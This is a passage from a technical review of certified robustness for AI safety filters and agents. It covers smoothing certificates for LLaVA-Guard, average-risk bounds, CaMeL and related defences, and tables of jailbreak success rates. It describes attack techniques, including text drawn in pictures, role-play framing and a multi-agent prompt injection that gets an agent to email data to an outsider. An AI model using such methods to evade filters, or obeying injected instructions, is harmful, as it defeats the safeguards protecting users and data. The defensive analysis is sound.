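Σ P′(z) Φ(k(z) − ε/σ).

The bound depends on how many tokens the attacker changes but not on which ones, so a program doesn't have to try every possible text. Adding noise to the picture also simplifies the mathematics. With text alone, many copies have the same ratio, and finding the worst filter means dividing a group of tied copies. The picture noise is continuous, which breaks the ties, so a single cutoff is always enough.

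Delattre and colleagues prefer random replacement to hiding because it gives stronger certificates for added tokens. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and 10,000 sampled copies, the difference is negligible, so the simpler formula closely approximates their results.

### An experiment with memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads a picture, a text and a written policy. The attacker cannot change the policy. They built a test set of 400 memes from Hateful Memes, a public collection. To do this, they erased the writing from the pictures and used LLaVA-Guard to find memes whose picture and text were each safe alone but unsafe together. Such cases are a natural test for a joint certificate, but they make up only 7.5% of MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark.

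The average certified budgets for added tokens were:

| Noise on | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Delattre and colleagues conclude in their slides that the joint certificate loses little compared with either separate one. But the radius of 3.76 in the last row applies to an attacker who adds one token, not three. In another comparison with the same β, the average radius at each meme's largest certified text budget was 3.21.

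The averages also cover only 100 memes, selected because at least one method with text noise gave them a non-trivial certificate. If the other 300 count as zero, the joint method's average text budget is about 0.77 tokens. The averages in the run-time comparison are also lower, with a radius of 2.07 and a text budget of 1.48 tokens for the standard method.

Certified accuracy measures more directly how often both budgets hold at once. At three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, it was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. These are presumably percentages of the selected memes, because 38% of all 400 would be 152, more than the number with any non-trivial certificate.

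Almost nothing was certifiable with five or more added tokens, which follows from the formula. With β = 0.25, the noise replaces all five tokens in only one copy in 1,024, so a meme can qualify only if the filter flags at least 9,998 of its 10,000 noisy copies. With six tokens, a meme would not qualify even if the filter flagged all 10,000.

A larger β allows for more tokens but leaves fewer memes with a certificate:

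| β | Memes certified | Average largest text budget | Average image radius at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

At β = 1, the noise replaces every token at the end of the text, so what the attacker writes there makes practically no difference. The average is exactly 8 because that was the largest budget Delattre and colleagues tried, not because the method reached its limit. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so the sample may have been tiny.

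A deployed filter would also have to decide in advance which positions count as the end of the text, because the finished prompt doesn't show where the original request stopped. If the chosen region starts too early, the noise damages the request itself, and if it starts too late, the certificate doesn't cover some of the attacker's tokens.

The certificate is much weaker against an attacker who may change any token in the text. Against this attacker, the average joint budget was 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. The noise has to cover the whole caption, and with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 the smoothed filter recognised only 34% of the unsafe memes, compared with 94% when the noise covered only the end. Captions are also short, and in one of the paper's examples, replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the label.

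Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. Running LLaVA-Guard on 10,000 noisy copies for several text budgets took nearly all of that time, and the joint formula added less than a second. A faster variant took about 44 seconds but gave smaller certificates.

### What the low threshold does

Delattre and colleagues set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the value that Chen and colleagues had used for a text filter. The smoothed filter therefore calls a meme unsafe if it flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. For changes to the picture alone, the certified radius is

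σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

A majority rule has τ = 0.5, which makes the second term zero. With the low threshold and σ = 1, the second term adds 3.91 to every radius:

| Share of copies flagged | Radius, majority rule | Radius, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (meme passes as safe) | 1.58 |
| 10% | none (meme passes as safe) | 2.63 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 6.24 |

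The average radius of 3.99 for the picture alone is what a meme would get if the filter flagged about 53% of its copies. Under a majority rule, its radius would be 0.08. (The experiment must have used more noise than σ = 0.5, since that setting cannot produce a radius above 3.61 with 10,000 copies.)

Delattre and colleagues call the low threshold conservative and write that in practice it requires a classifier that is very confident in its unsafe label. This is true of the text budget, since covering one added token at β = 0.25 requires the filter to flag more than 75% of copies, but not of the image radius, as the first row of the table shows. As with Chen and colleagues' text filter, a majority rule at this β could not cover even one added token.

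The threshold does make attacks hard, because the attacker has to get nearly every noisy copy past the filter. Delattre and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on 20 memes, changing the picture and the added text in turn. At the certified budget, the attack reached 74% safe. They describe this as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the decision threshold, but that would contradict their certificate. The figure makes sense if it is the average share of copies that the filter labelled safe.

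On that reading, the attack left about 26% of copies flagged, which would usually be too few for a majority rule but is far above τ. Tripling the image budget raised the safe share only to 77%, while four extra tokens raised it to 90%. The certificate may therefore be quite conservative for images, although 20 rounds of a single attack are weak evidence for this.

Like the text filter, a working version would need many copies to catch a meme that an attack has pushed to the edge of its certificate. With 10,000 copies, it would flag none of them in 63% of cases. To catch such a meme 99% of the time, it would need about 100,000 copies. The faster variant takes 44 seconds for 10,000 copies, so it would take more than seven minutes for each input.

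Delattre and colleagues also applied MMCert-style subsampling to 100 of their memes, apparently with a different threshold. When they kept half of each input, LLaVA-Guard flagged 12% of the samples on average, yet they report that no meme exceeded τ. That is impossible if τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, because the average could not exceed τ either. Their conclusion that subsampling certifies nothing here is probably still right for most of these memes. To certify against even one changed element, the flagged share must be larger than the share of elements kept. The average fell short at every setting, from 12% when they kept half to 1.8% when they kept 5%.

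The main drawback of a low threshold is more false alarms on harmless inputs, and Delattre and colleagues don't report how often these occur. Their accuracy figures cover only memes that LLaVA-Guard had already labelled unsafe. They checked that noise in the image alone doesn't trigger an unsafe label, but they give no rate precise enough for a threshold this low. The threshold came from harmless text prompts given to a different filter, so it is weak evidence of how often LLaVA-Guard mislabels a harmless captioned photograph with noise added.

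With 10,000 noisy copies per input, one flagged copy is a share of 10⁻⁴, which exceeds τ, so the smoothed filter blocks the input. The filter would block fewer than 1% of harmless inputs only if LLaVA-Guard flagged fewer than about one in a million of their noisy copies. If LLaVA-Guard flagged one in 10,000, the filter would block 63% of harmless inputs.

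## Guarantees about average risk and about permitted actions

The certificates for text and images cover only inputs close to an original input. Two other kinds of guarantee do not depend on this closeness. One limits how often a system fails on inputs from a stated distribution, such as the prompts a company expects to receive. The other limits which actions a system can take, such as sending email or moving money, whatever its language model writes.

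### Certifying a miss rate

Let R be a filter's miss rate, the probability that it passes an attack drawn at random from a distribution D. A certificate of average risk has the form

with confidence 1 − δ, R ≤ ε.

To obtain such a certificate, a tester draws attacks from D, counts how many the filter misses, and applies the Clopper-Pearson method, as smoothing does with noisy copies. The certificate has confidence 1 − δ, meaning that at most a share δ of such tests would produce a false certificate. If the filter misses none of m attacks, the tester can certify that its miss rate R is at most 1 − δ^(1/m). For example, 299 attacks without a miss establish a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. D can contain any attacks the tester can sample, including role-plays and doctored pictures, but the certificate assumes that future attacks also come from D.

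*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies filters that consist of a general-purpose language model and a written prompt telling it what to block. The simpler of its two methods generates 20 candidate prompts, tests each on attacks set aside for this purpose, and chooses the certified candidate that passes the most harmless inputs. Any bad candidate among the 20 could pass the test by luck, so the method allows each only a twentieth of the total error δ. The second method keeps rewriting prompts in response to the test results. It limits how much each result reveals, because otherwise the prompts could end up fitting only the test set.

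Most of their tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. They set limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the miss rate, with 90% confidence. The simpler method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings, while the second found one in every setting. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data. But these limits are loose for a security product, and meeting the strictest one meant blocking more harmless inputs. With GPT-4o-mini as the filter, the second method's prompt passed only 58% of the harmless inputs in one collection at the 10% limit, compared with 86% at the 30% limit.

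*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives image certificates a guarantee that holds on average. It replaces smoothing's many runs with a quick check and uses sample images to decide how strict the check should be. On average, at most a share α of future images will pass the check even though an attacker has changed their label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the check approved 56% of images after one run of the network with α = 5%, while smoothing certified 70% using 1,950 runs. Both needed 50 more runs to choose the label. The guarantee allows for the worst possible change to each image, but only if the change stays within this small radius and the original images come from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker who creates a jailbreak from scratch doesn't have to meet either condition.

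### Repeated tries

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each try is an independent draw from D and the miss rate is 1%, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. The 299 clean tests that certify a 1% miss rate are therefore about as many as the tries an attacker needs to get past such a filter almost certainly. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 300 tries, the miss rate would have to be under 0.017%, which would take about 17,500 tests without a miss to certify.

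Real tries are often not independent. Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker submit up to 100 variations of each attack. Their prompt for the 10% limit missed about 2% of single attacks, so at least one of 100 independent tries would have succeeded 87% of the time, but the measured rate was at most 7%. Variations of a blocked attack were evidently likely to be blocked too. For prompts from two ordinary optimisers, which aim only for good average performance, miss rates reached 80% after 40 tries for one and 100 tries for the other. Jawad and colleagues point out that the certificate does not cover this test, and their prompt for the 10% limit also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

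Long conversations raise the same problem. If a model is safe in each turn with probability at least p, the simplest lower bound on the probability that it stays safe for all k turns is pᵏ, so 99% per turn becomes 82% over 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve this bound by using regularities in how conversations develop.

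### An attacker who chooses the inputs

Guarantees about average risk can fail even without an attacker. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold. Thresholds chosen to keep the error rate at or below 20% on one set of questions led to error rates of about 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama 3.1-8B on a second set, which nobody had picked to cause errors.

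An attacker picks inputs to cause errors. Suppose a filter misses 1% of prompts drawn from a distribution D. An attacker who finds one missed prompt can send it every time, and the filter then misses 100% of that attacker's prompts. A certificate for the 1% rate is still true, because it describes random draws from D and puts no limit on the worst prompt in D. The attacker can also use prompts that could never come from D. Testers can add known jailbreaks to D, but this covers only attackers who draw from the same jailbreaks in the same proportions.

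However, a lower bound on the failure rate holds against an attacker. If a model gives harmful replies in at least 70% of conversations from D, an attacker can achieve that rate by sampling from D, and may achieve a higher one by choosing which conversations to use. Average-risk certificates can therefore show that a model is unsafe under attack, but not that it is safe.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, computed such bounds for conversations about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. For each of 68 scenarios, they collected 100 questions related to a harmful goal and linked those with similar meanings. They then generated random conversations from the questions, in several ways, and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic. Each interval came from 50 conversations. The medians for cybercrime include the following:

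| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Linked questions ending close to the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly safe in the first column and much less so in the second, while DeepSeek-R1 does worse in the first. Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, which gives an upper limit of 7.1%, the lowest any model could have scored. That figure doesn't limit what a skilled attacker could achieve with their own questions.

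In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for describing such distributions, including ones with images. They showed that the multimodal model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe answers at least 90% of the time in simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because local failures are inevitable in such a large space of inputs. This may be right for the text a model writes, but stronger guarantees are possible for its actions.

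The distribution can also be over replies rather than prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a model that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally comply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Its program treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, and searches the branches most likely to turn harmful. Once a partial reply counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the program adds the whole branch's probability to a running total. It counts unexplored branches as zero, so the total cannot exceed the true probability.

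This lower bound is certain, so it needs no δ. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and put the probability between 0 and 4.9%, while the tree search proved that it was at least 6 in 10 million. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1.2 million tries for an even chance of success. The upper bound comes from sampling, so the true rate could be 80,000 times higher. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as "harmful" if it contained one of three listed terms, so harmless replies could be counted too.

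### Limiting what an agent can do

Agents are language models that can use tools, for instance to search a mailbox or make a payment. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that protects agents from prompt injection without relying on the model to recognise it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A user might, for example, ask an agent to find Bob's address in the team's messages and send him a reminder.

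1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the messages, writes a short program: read the messages, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a security policy.

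If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. For a request u and any untrusted content d,

steps taken(u, d) ⊆ steps in the plan for u.

The content may influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. It can also change the values the plan uses. For example, a planted message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and then only the policy could stop the agent from sending the reminder to the attacker.

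CaMeL does not ensure that the text is harmless. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's author can still influence the summary. CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt, so a user who types a jailbreak is outside its threat model.

CaMeL has no complete proof that its interpreter enforces the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways in which secrets could leak without CaMeL recording it. In one, a program reveals a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, which the interpreter does not record. In the other, whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and CaMeL's retry loop doesn't limit how often this can happen. They also built an alternative whose interpreter has security proofs checked in Lean.

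Turning the policies on also halved CaMeL's rate of completed tasks on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues instead add a check of the whole plan before it runs, for example to confirm that no branch disconnects a computer before someone has approved it. This avoids spending time on a plan that the policy would block at the last step.

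### Several protected agents

The guarantee for one agent does not extend to a group of agents that give each other tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for data from a database and a third to send a summary of it to a colleague, with all three protected by CaMeL. The first two agents treated the data as untrusted, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third, which treats requests as trusted user input. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent's privileged model, and the agent emailed the data to an outsider. As with WPA2's handshake and encryption, each part met its own definition of security, but the combination was insecure.

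To remedy this, the researchers send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. A tester who saw only the 0.2% might have assumed that the guarantee still held. The separate channels reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

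### Proved actions and measured text

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates its claim about actions from its claim about text. The system ranks its inputs by source, with the operator's instructions highest, followed by the user's request, documents, and web pages. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest of their ranks. A small program outside the model takes the task from the highest-ranked source and allows an action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough.

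Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which a low-ranked source could change the task or authorise an action. A mathematical argument extends this to inputs that pass through any number of steps. The result holds even if someone deliberately trained the model to misbehave, because the program determines authority without using the model. The result assumes that the program is uncompromised and that every input is labelled with its correct source.

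The text has no such guarantee. The model first rewrites lower-ranked inputs to remove embedded commands, then receives them with labels showing their rank. With this defence, a Gemma 4 model resisted 94% of injections, up from 27%, but only 87% when attackers adapted to the defence. In one failure, the model followed an injected instruction and wrote a haiku instead of the requested summary. The share of ordinary tasks completed well fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of one task out of 30.

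### Which part of the claim changes

All three kinds of guarantee can be compared using the earlier formula, H ⟹ for all a ∈ A, P(S, a):

| | Worst-case certificate | Average-risk certificate | Guarantee on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the system | a classifier | a model or filter | the program around the model |
| A, the inputs | every input within a set distance | random draws from a distribution | all content from untrusted sources |
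| P, the property | the label stays the same | failures are rare | only permitted actions occur |
| H, the main assumption | the system computes what the analysis assumes | future inputs come from the same distribution | source labels and the controlling program are correct |

An average-risk certificate does not hold for every input, so repeated attempts can eventually defeat it. A guarantee about permitted actions does hold for every input under its assumptions, so the millionth injection is no more likely than the first to cause a forbidden action. This broader guarantee is possible because permission to act is much easier to define than harmless text. But a chatbot without tools has no actions to restrict, and CaMeL would not stop its user from asking how to build a weapon.

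## Which realistic multimodal attacks the certificates cover

A chatbot without tools depends on its safety training and filters, so a certified filter helps it only if the certificate covers the jailbreaks people use. Researchers have collected many of these jailbreaks in public benchmarks and measured how often they succeed.

### Jailbreaks in public benchmarks

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on these models into two groups. Perturbation attacks make calculated changes to a picture's pixels, while prompt-manipulation attacks change what the picture shows or how the text words the request. The paper cites UMK, a perturbation attack from 2024 that got models to answer 96% of the harmful questions in AdvBench.

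A defence can work well against one kind of attack and badly against another. Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on the model LLaVA. They scored each by the chance that it rates an attacked input as more suspicious than a safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. HiddenDetect, an older detector, scored 0.99 against one pixel attack but 0.45 against MML, which puts text inside a picture. Another, GradSafe, scored 1.00 against MML but 0.06 against the attack UMK. Liang and colleagues' own detector scored above 0.999 against all five attacks, but these attacks predate it and so weren't designed to evade it.

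The broadest recent measurements come from Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*. They generated 47,524 attacks against openly available models, then tried 1,100 of each type on other models, including commercial ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, list this kind of transfer from a substitute model among the typical forms of visual jailbreak. The success rates from June 2026 include:

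| Attack | What it relies on | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | picture and text together | 49% | 39% | 38% |
| IDEATOR | several turns of conversation | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| MML | text inside a picture | 85% | 15% | 43% |
| FC Attack | text in a flowchart | 71% | 67% | 37% |
| CS-DJ | text inside a picture, with distractions | 83% | 78% | 66% |

An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded. Gallivanone and colleagues caution that recent models rarely give a complete harmful answer, and that harmful passages usually appear within longer, otherwise harmless replies. They therefore use the success rates to compare models rather than to measure harm in absolute terms.

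Success rates can also change a lot from one version of a model to the next. MML succeeded 56% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 3% on Opus 4.7 and 15% on Opus 4.8. CS-DJ, which also puts text in pictures, stayed between 75% and 78%, so whatever reduced MML's success evidently did little against it.

Some attacks split a harmful meaning between a picture and a text that are each harmless alone. Delattre and colleagues tested their joint certificate on memes that work this way. BAP is the closest of the five attacks to this type, although its picture and text need not be harmless alone.

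Role-play keeps the harmful aim and changes how the user presents it. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six framings (one of them a story), five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of giving the instruction, typed or drawn in a picture. They sent the resulting 16,320 inputs to 16 models. In results from August 2026, the average success rate ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The framing made the biggest difference. Pictures of identity credentials or authorisation documents also made models noticeably more likely to comply.

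Putting an instruction in an image did not consistently work better than typing it, so the high rates for MML, FC Attack and CS-DJ probably depend on more than putting the words in an image.

GPT-5's 2.17% is far below the rates for GPT-5.5 in the table, but the two benchmarks are hard to compare. They use different attacks, and Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. They also used GPT-5 as the judge, so it graded its own replies.

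Attackers can also speak a request or try many variations of it. *Omni-UBench* (2026) includes spoken versions of written jailbreaks among its 22 attack variants. In experiments by Jawad and colleagues, one text filter missed 80% of attacks once the attacker had tried 40 variations of each.

### Coverage by type of certificate

The table below compares these attacks with the worst-case certificates for pictures, text and both together. "Conditional" means the certificate covers the attack only if the stated condition holds.

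| Attack | Picture certificate | Text certificate | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Covered up to the radius | Not covered: assumes a fixed picture | Covered up to the radius |
| Short string added to the text | Not covered: assumes a fixed text | Covered up to the token limit | Covered up to the token limit |
| Text drawn in the picture | Not covered, unless very faint: pixels change too much | Not covered: the words are in the picture | Not covered, unless very faint: pixels change too much |
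| Harmless picture and text that combine | Conditional: the filter flags the original pair, and only the picture changes slightly | Conditional: the filter flags the original pair, and only the text changes slightly | Conditional: the filter flags the original pair, and both changes are small |
| Role-play | Not covered: the text changes | Not covered: too many tokens change | Not covered: too many tokens change |
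| Request spread over several turns | Not covered: the text changes | Not covered: each turn may look harmless | Not covered: each turn may look harmless |
| Speech | Not covered: no audio input | Not covered: no audio input | Not covered: no audio input |
| Repeated tries | Conditional: every try stays within the radius | Conditional: every try stays within the token limit | Conditional: every try stays within both limits |

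An average-risk certificate could apply to any row if future attacks come from the distribution the tester sampled. A guarantee on actions covers instructions hidden in untrusted content, whatever form they take, but not a harmful reply to the user's own request.

Even the first row is less reassuring than it looks. Gallivanone and colleagues mention a benchmark that includes three versions of a pixel attack, called ADV-16, ADV-64 and ADV-inf. The numbers give the largest change to any colour value, in grey levels out of 255, and ADV-inf has no limit. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 16 levels produces an ℓ2 distance of

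√150,528 × 16/255 ≈ 24.

Delattre and colleagues' joint certificate had an average radius of 3.76, and their certificate for changes to the picture alone averaged 3.99. Both are far too small to cover ADV-16. A radius of 3.76 covers a change of only about two and a half grey levels if the attacker spreads it evenly across the picture.

Repeated tries don't weaken a worst-case certificate in theory, because it holds for every input in the perturbation set. But a smoothed filter may draw new random copies each time, so an attacker who finds an input at the edge of the certificate could get it through by sending it repeatedly. Erase-and-check uses no random sampling, so it avoids this problem as long as the filter inside it always gives the same answer to the same text.

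Smoothing could also certify small changes to a recording, since a recording, like a picture, is a list of numbers. But distance is a poor guide to what people hear. Delaying a one-second, 500-hertz tone by a thousandth of a second swaps its peaks and troughs. If the tone is recorded at 16,000 values per second and a tenth of the maximum volume, the delayed version is a distance of about 18 from the original, yet nobody would notice the delay.

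### Turning 1,000 pixels black

Text drawn in a picture shows how quickly an attacker can leave the certified radius. Turning 1,000 white pixels black changes 3,000 colour values from 1 to 0, so the ℓ2 distance is

√3,000 ≈ 55.

This is almost 15 times the joint certificate's average radius of 3.76. That radius covers turning up to four white pixels black, since changing four gives a distance of √(3 × 4) = 3.46 and changing five gives √(3 × 5) = 3.87.

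A letter in a font five pixels wide and seven high takes around 15 black pixels, so a thousand pixels are enough for about 65 letters, or one short sentence. Four pixels would make only a full stop. The sentence would fit inside the radius only if its letters were at most 17 grey levels darker than the white background.

The calculation assumes that colour values run from 0 to 1. Delattre and colleagues do not state their scale, but they follow the smoothing method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), which removes the added noise with an image-generating model and then classifies the result. That model expects values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve each radius to convert it to the usual 0-to-1 scale. If Delattre and colleagues did not, their radius of 3.76 would be 1.88 on the usual scale, which covers only one black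 pixel. The sentence is far outside the certificate in either case.

### Attackers who write the whole input

A larger radius would help with some of these attacks, but many jailbreaks have no original from which to measure a distance. For a filter F, the certificate has the form

F(x) = unsafe ⟹ F(x′) = unsafe, for every x′ within the budget around x.

To use a certificate, a defender needs an original input x that the filter flags. Content moderation often provides one, because someone who wants to post a particular hateful meme (x) has to keep it recognisable in the altered copy (x′). A chatbot user who wants a forbidden answer can instead write a new story or draw a new flowchart. The closest thing to an original is then the bare request, which may be hundreds of tokens away from what the user submits. The role-plays and other public jailbreaks in Pratap and colleagues' audit averaged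 about 400 tokens.

If no flagged input lies within the budget of the attacker's input, the certificate is still true but doesn't apply to the attack. The smoothed filter would flag every x′ that the theorem covers even without a certificate, and the theorem only removes the need to test each one. Protection against inputs that an attacker writes from scratch depends on how often the filter recognises them, which only tests can measure.

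*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of global and Korean-specific risks, reports that GuardReasoner-VL, a filter with three billion parameters, labeled 34.51% of the unsafe inputs in one part of the benchmark as safe, and 49.58% in the other. If an operator smoothed this filter and used a majority vote, some of those inputs could receive a certificate for the label "safe", just as some misclassified images receive certificates for the wrong label.

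MM-SafetyBench pairs malicious questions with related pictures or with pictures of keywords. Delattre and colleagues found that 126 of its 1,680 samples (7.5%) met their "interaction-only" condition, meaning that the filter LLaVA-Guard passed the text alone and the picture alone but flagged the two together. This figure measures how often the filter's unsafe label depended on the combination, not how many attacks the certificates cover.

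The share of attacks that the certificate covers could be higher or lower than 7.5%. The theorem applies to any input the smoothed filter flags, including one whose text is harmful alone, so the certificate could cover samples outside the 7.5%. But some of the 126 samples may have certificates too small to be useful. Delattre and colleagues give an average text budget of 3.62 tokens and an average image radius of 3.37 for these samples, but not the share they could certify at any particular budget.

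The 7.5% figure also depends on which pairs LLaVA-Guard flags. It excludes harmful pairs that LLaVA-Guard fails to flag and includes pairs with harmful text if the filter misses the harm in the text alone. The benchmark doesn't measure how often real attackers combine harmless parts, because researchers put it together.

### Whether attackers need small changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued more generally that researchers had concentrated on tiny changes without showing that real attackers were restricted to them. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover it or knock it over. The paper recommended starting with what attackers in a particular setting want and are able to do.

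An attacker may not need to change anything, since every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs. Smoothing can add to these mistakes. With σ = 1 and noise on a quarter of the tokens at the end of the text, Delattre and colleagues' smoothed filter missed 9% of the memes that the ordinary filter had flagged, even without an attack.

Research on jailbreaks supports Gilmer and co-authors. Xu and colleagues note that most attacks need only the public chat window or API. Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt also take fewer queries and less computing than those that search for individual tokens, so an attacker often needs more resources to make small changes.

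In their slides, Delattre and colleagues give the usual reply that developers who patch one attack at a time soon face another, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within its budget. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* notes that defences without certificates remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

This reply is right about automated searches. A program can search for effective pixel patterns or token strings without any human skill, but however long it runs, it cannot find one within the certified budget, because none exists. How much this helps depends on the budget. Erase-and-check can cover suffixes of 20 tokens, the length of the usual GCG suffix, so it blocks a popular attack on any request that its filter recognises as harmful. The joint certificate covers only about three added tokens and a few grey levels, and the same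 search programs can exceed both limits.

Small changes matter more when the attacker and the user are different people. Someone who hides an instruction in a picture and hopes that others will upload it has good reason to keep the change invisible. A limit on the size of the change is then a realistic constraint, although even an invisible change can exceed the radii that can be certified today.

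### Vassilev's impossibility result

Certificates cover little, and Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no set of guardrails can be complete, using a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST and published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

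The argument rests on three premises:

- Prompts can be of any length.
- The policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt.
- The guardrails amount to a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

For any number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x.

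Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. Then a program could search through all pairs of forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and output the prompt from the first pair the checker accepts. The program's length would be a fixed amount plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. For large n, this length is less than n, so a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can't verify any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true.

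Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statements concern the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining this length. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains a particular word. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies to it, but a simple search for the word blocks them all.

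*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states more exactly when a perfect guard is possible for the output of a model that can produce any text. A guard can block all forbidden texts and no others only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, a guard can still block every forbidden text, but it must also block infinitely many permitted ones, which makes it less useful.

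Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. But nobody could compile such a list, and Vassilev similarly argues that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

Every practical guardrail may well have some prompt that defeats it, because nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request and language offers endless ways to disguise one. The attack success rates in recent benchmarks are better evidence for this than the theorem. Neither the benchmarks nor the theorem conflicts with a robustness certificate, which covers only one filter's label on a limited set of inputs.

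The theorem provides no method for finding a prompt that works, and Vassilev's advice to defenders is sensible whether or not the proof succeeds. As Help Net Security summarises it, developers should search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks. The goal is to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have.

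## How a certificate should state its scope

A certificate that covers only small changes can still be useful if the people who rely on it know what it covers. Cryptographers have long argued about how to describe the scope of their own results, including whether to call them proofs.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to drop the terms "proof of security" and "provable security". They write that most people take a proved theorem to be completely certain and don't expect to read or question a proof outside their own field. They prefer the word "argument", because any educated person can try to follow an argument and perhaps dispute it. They don't object to proofs themselves. They list four components of provable security, then describe an ideal fifth step in which cryptographers interpret the theorem for practitioners and promise exactly what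 it establishes.

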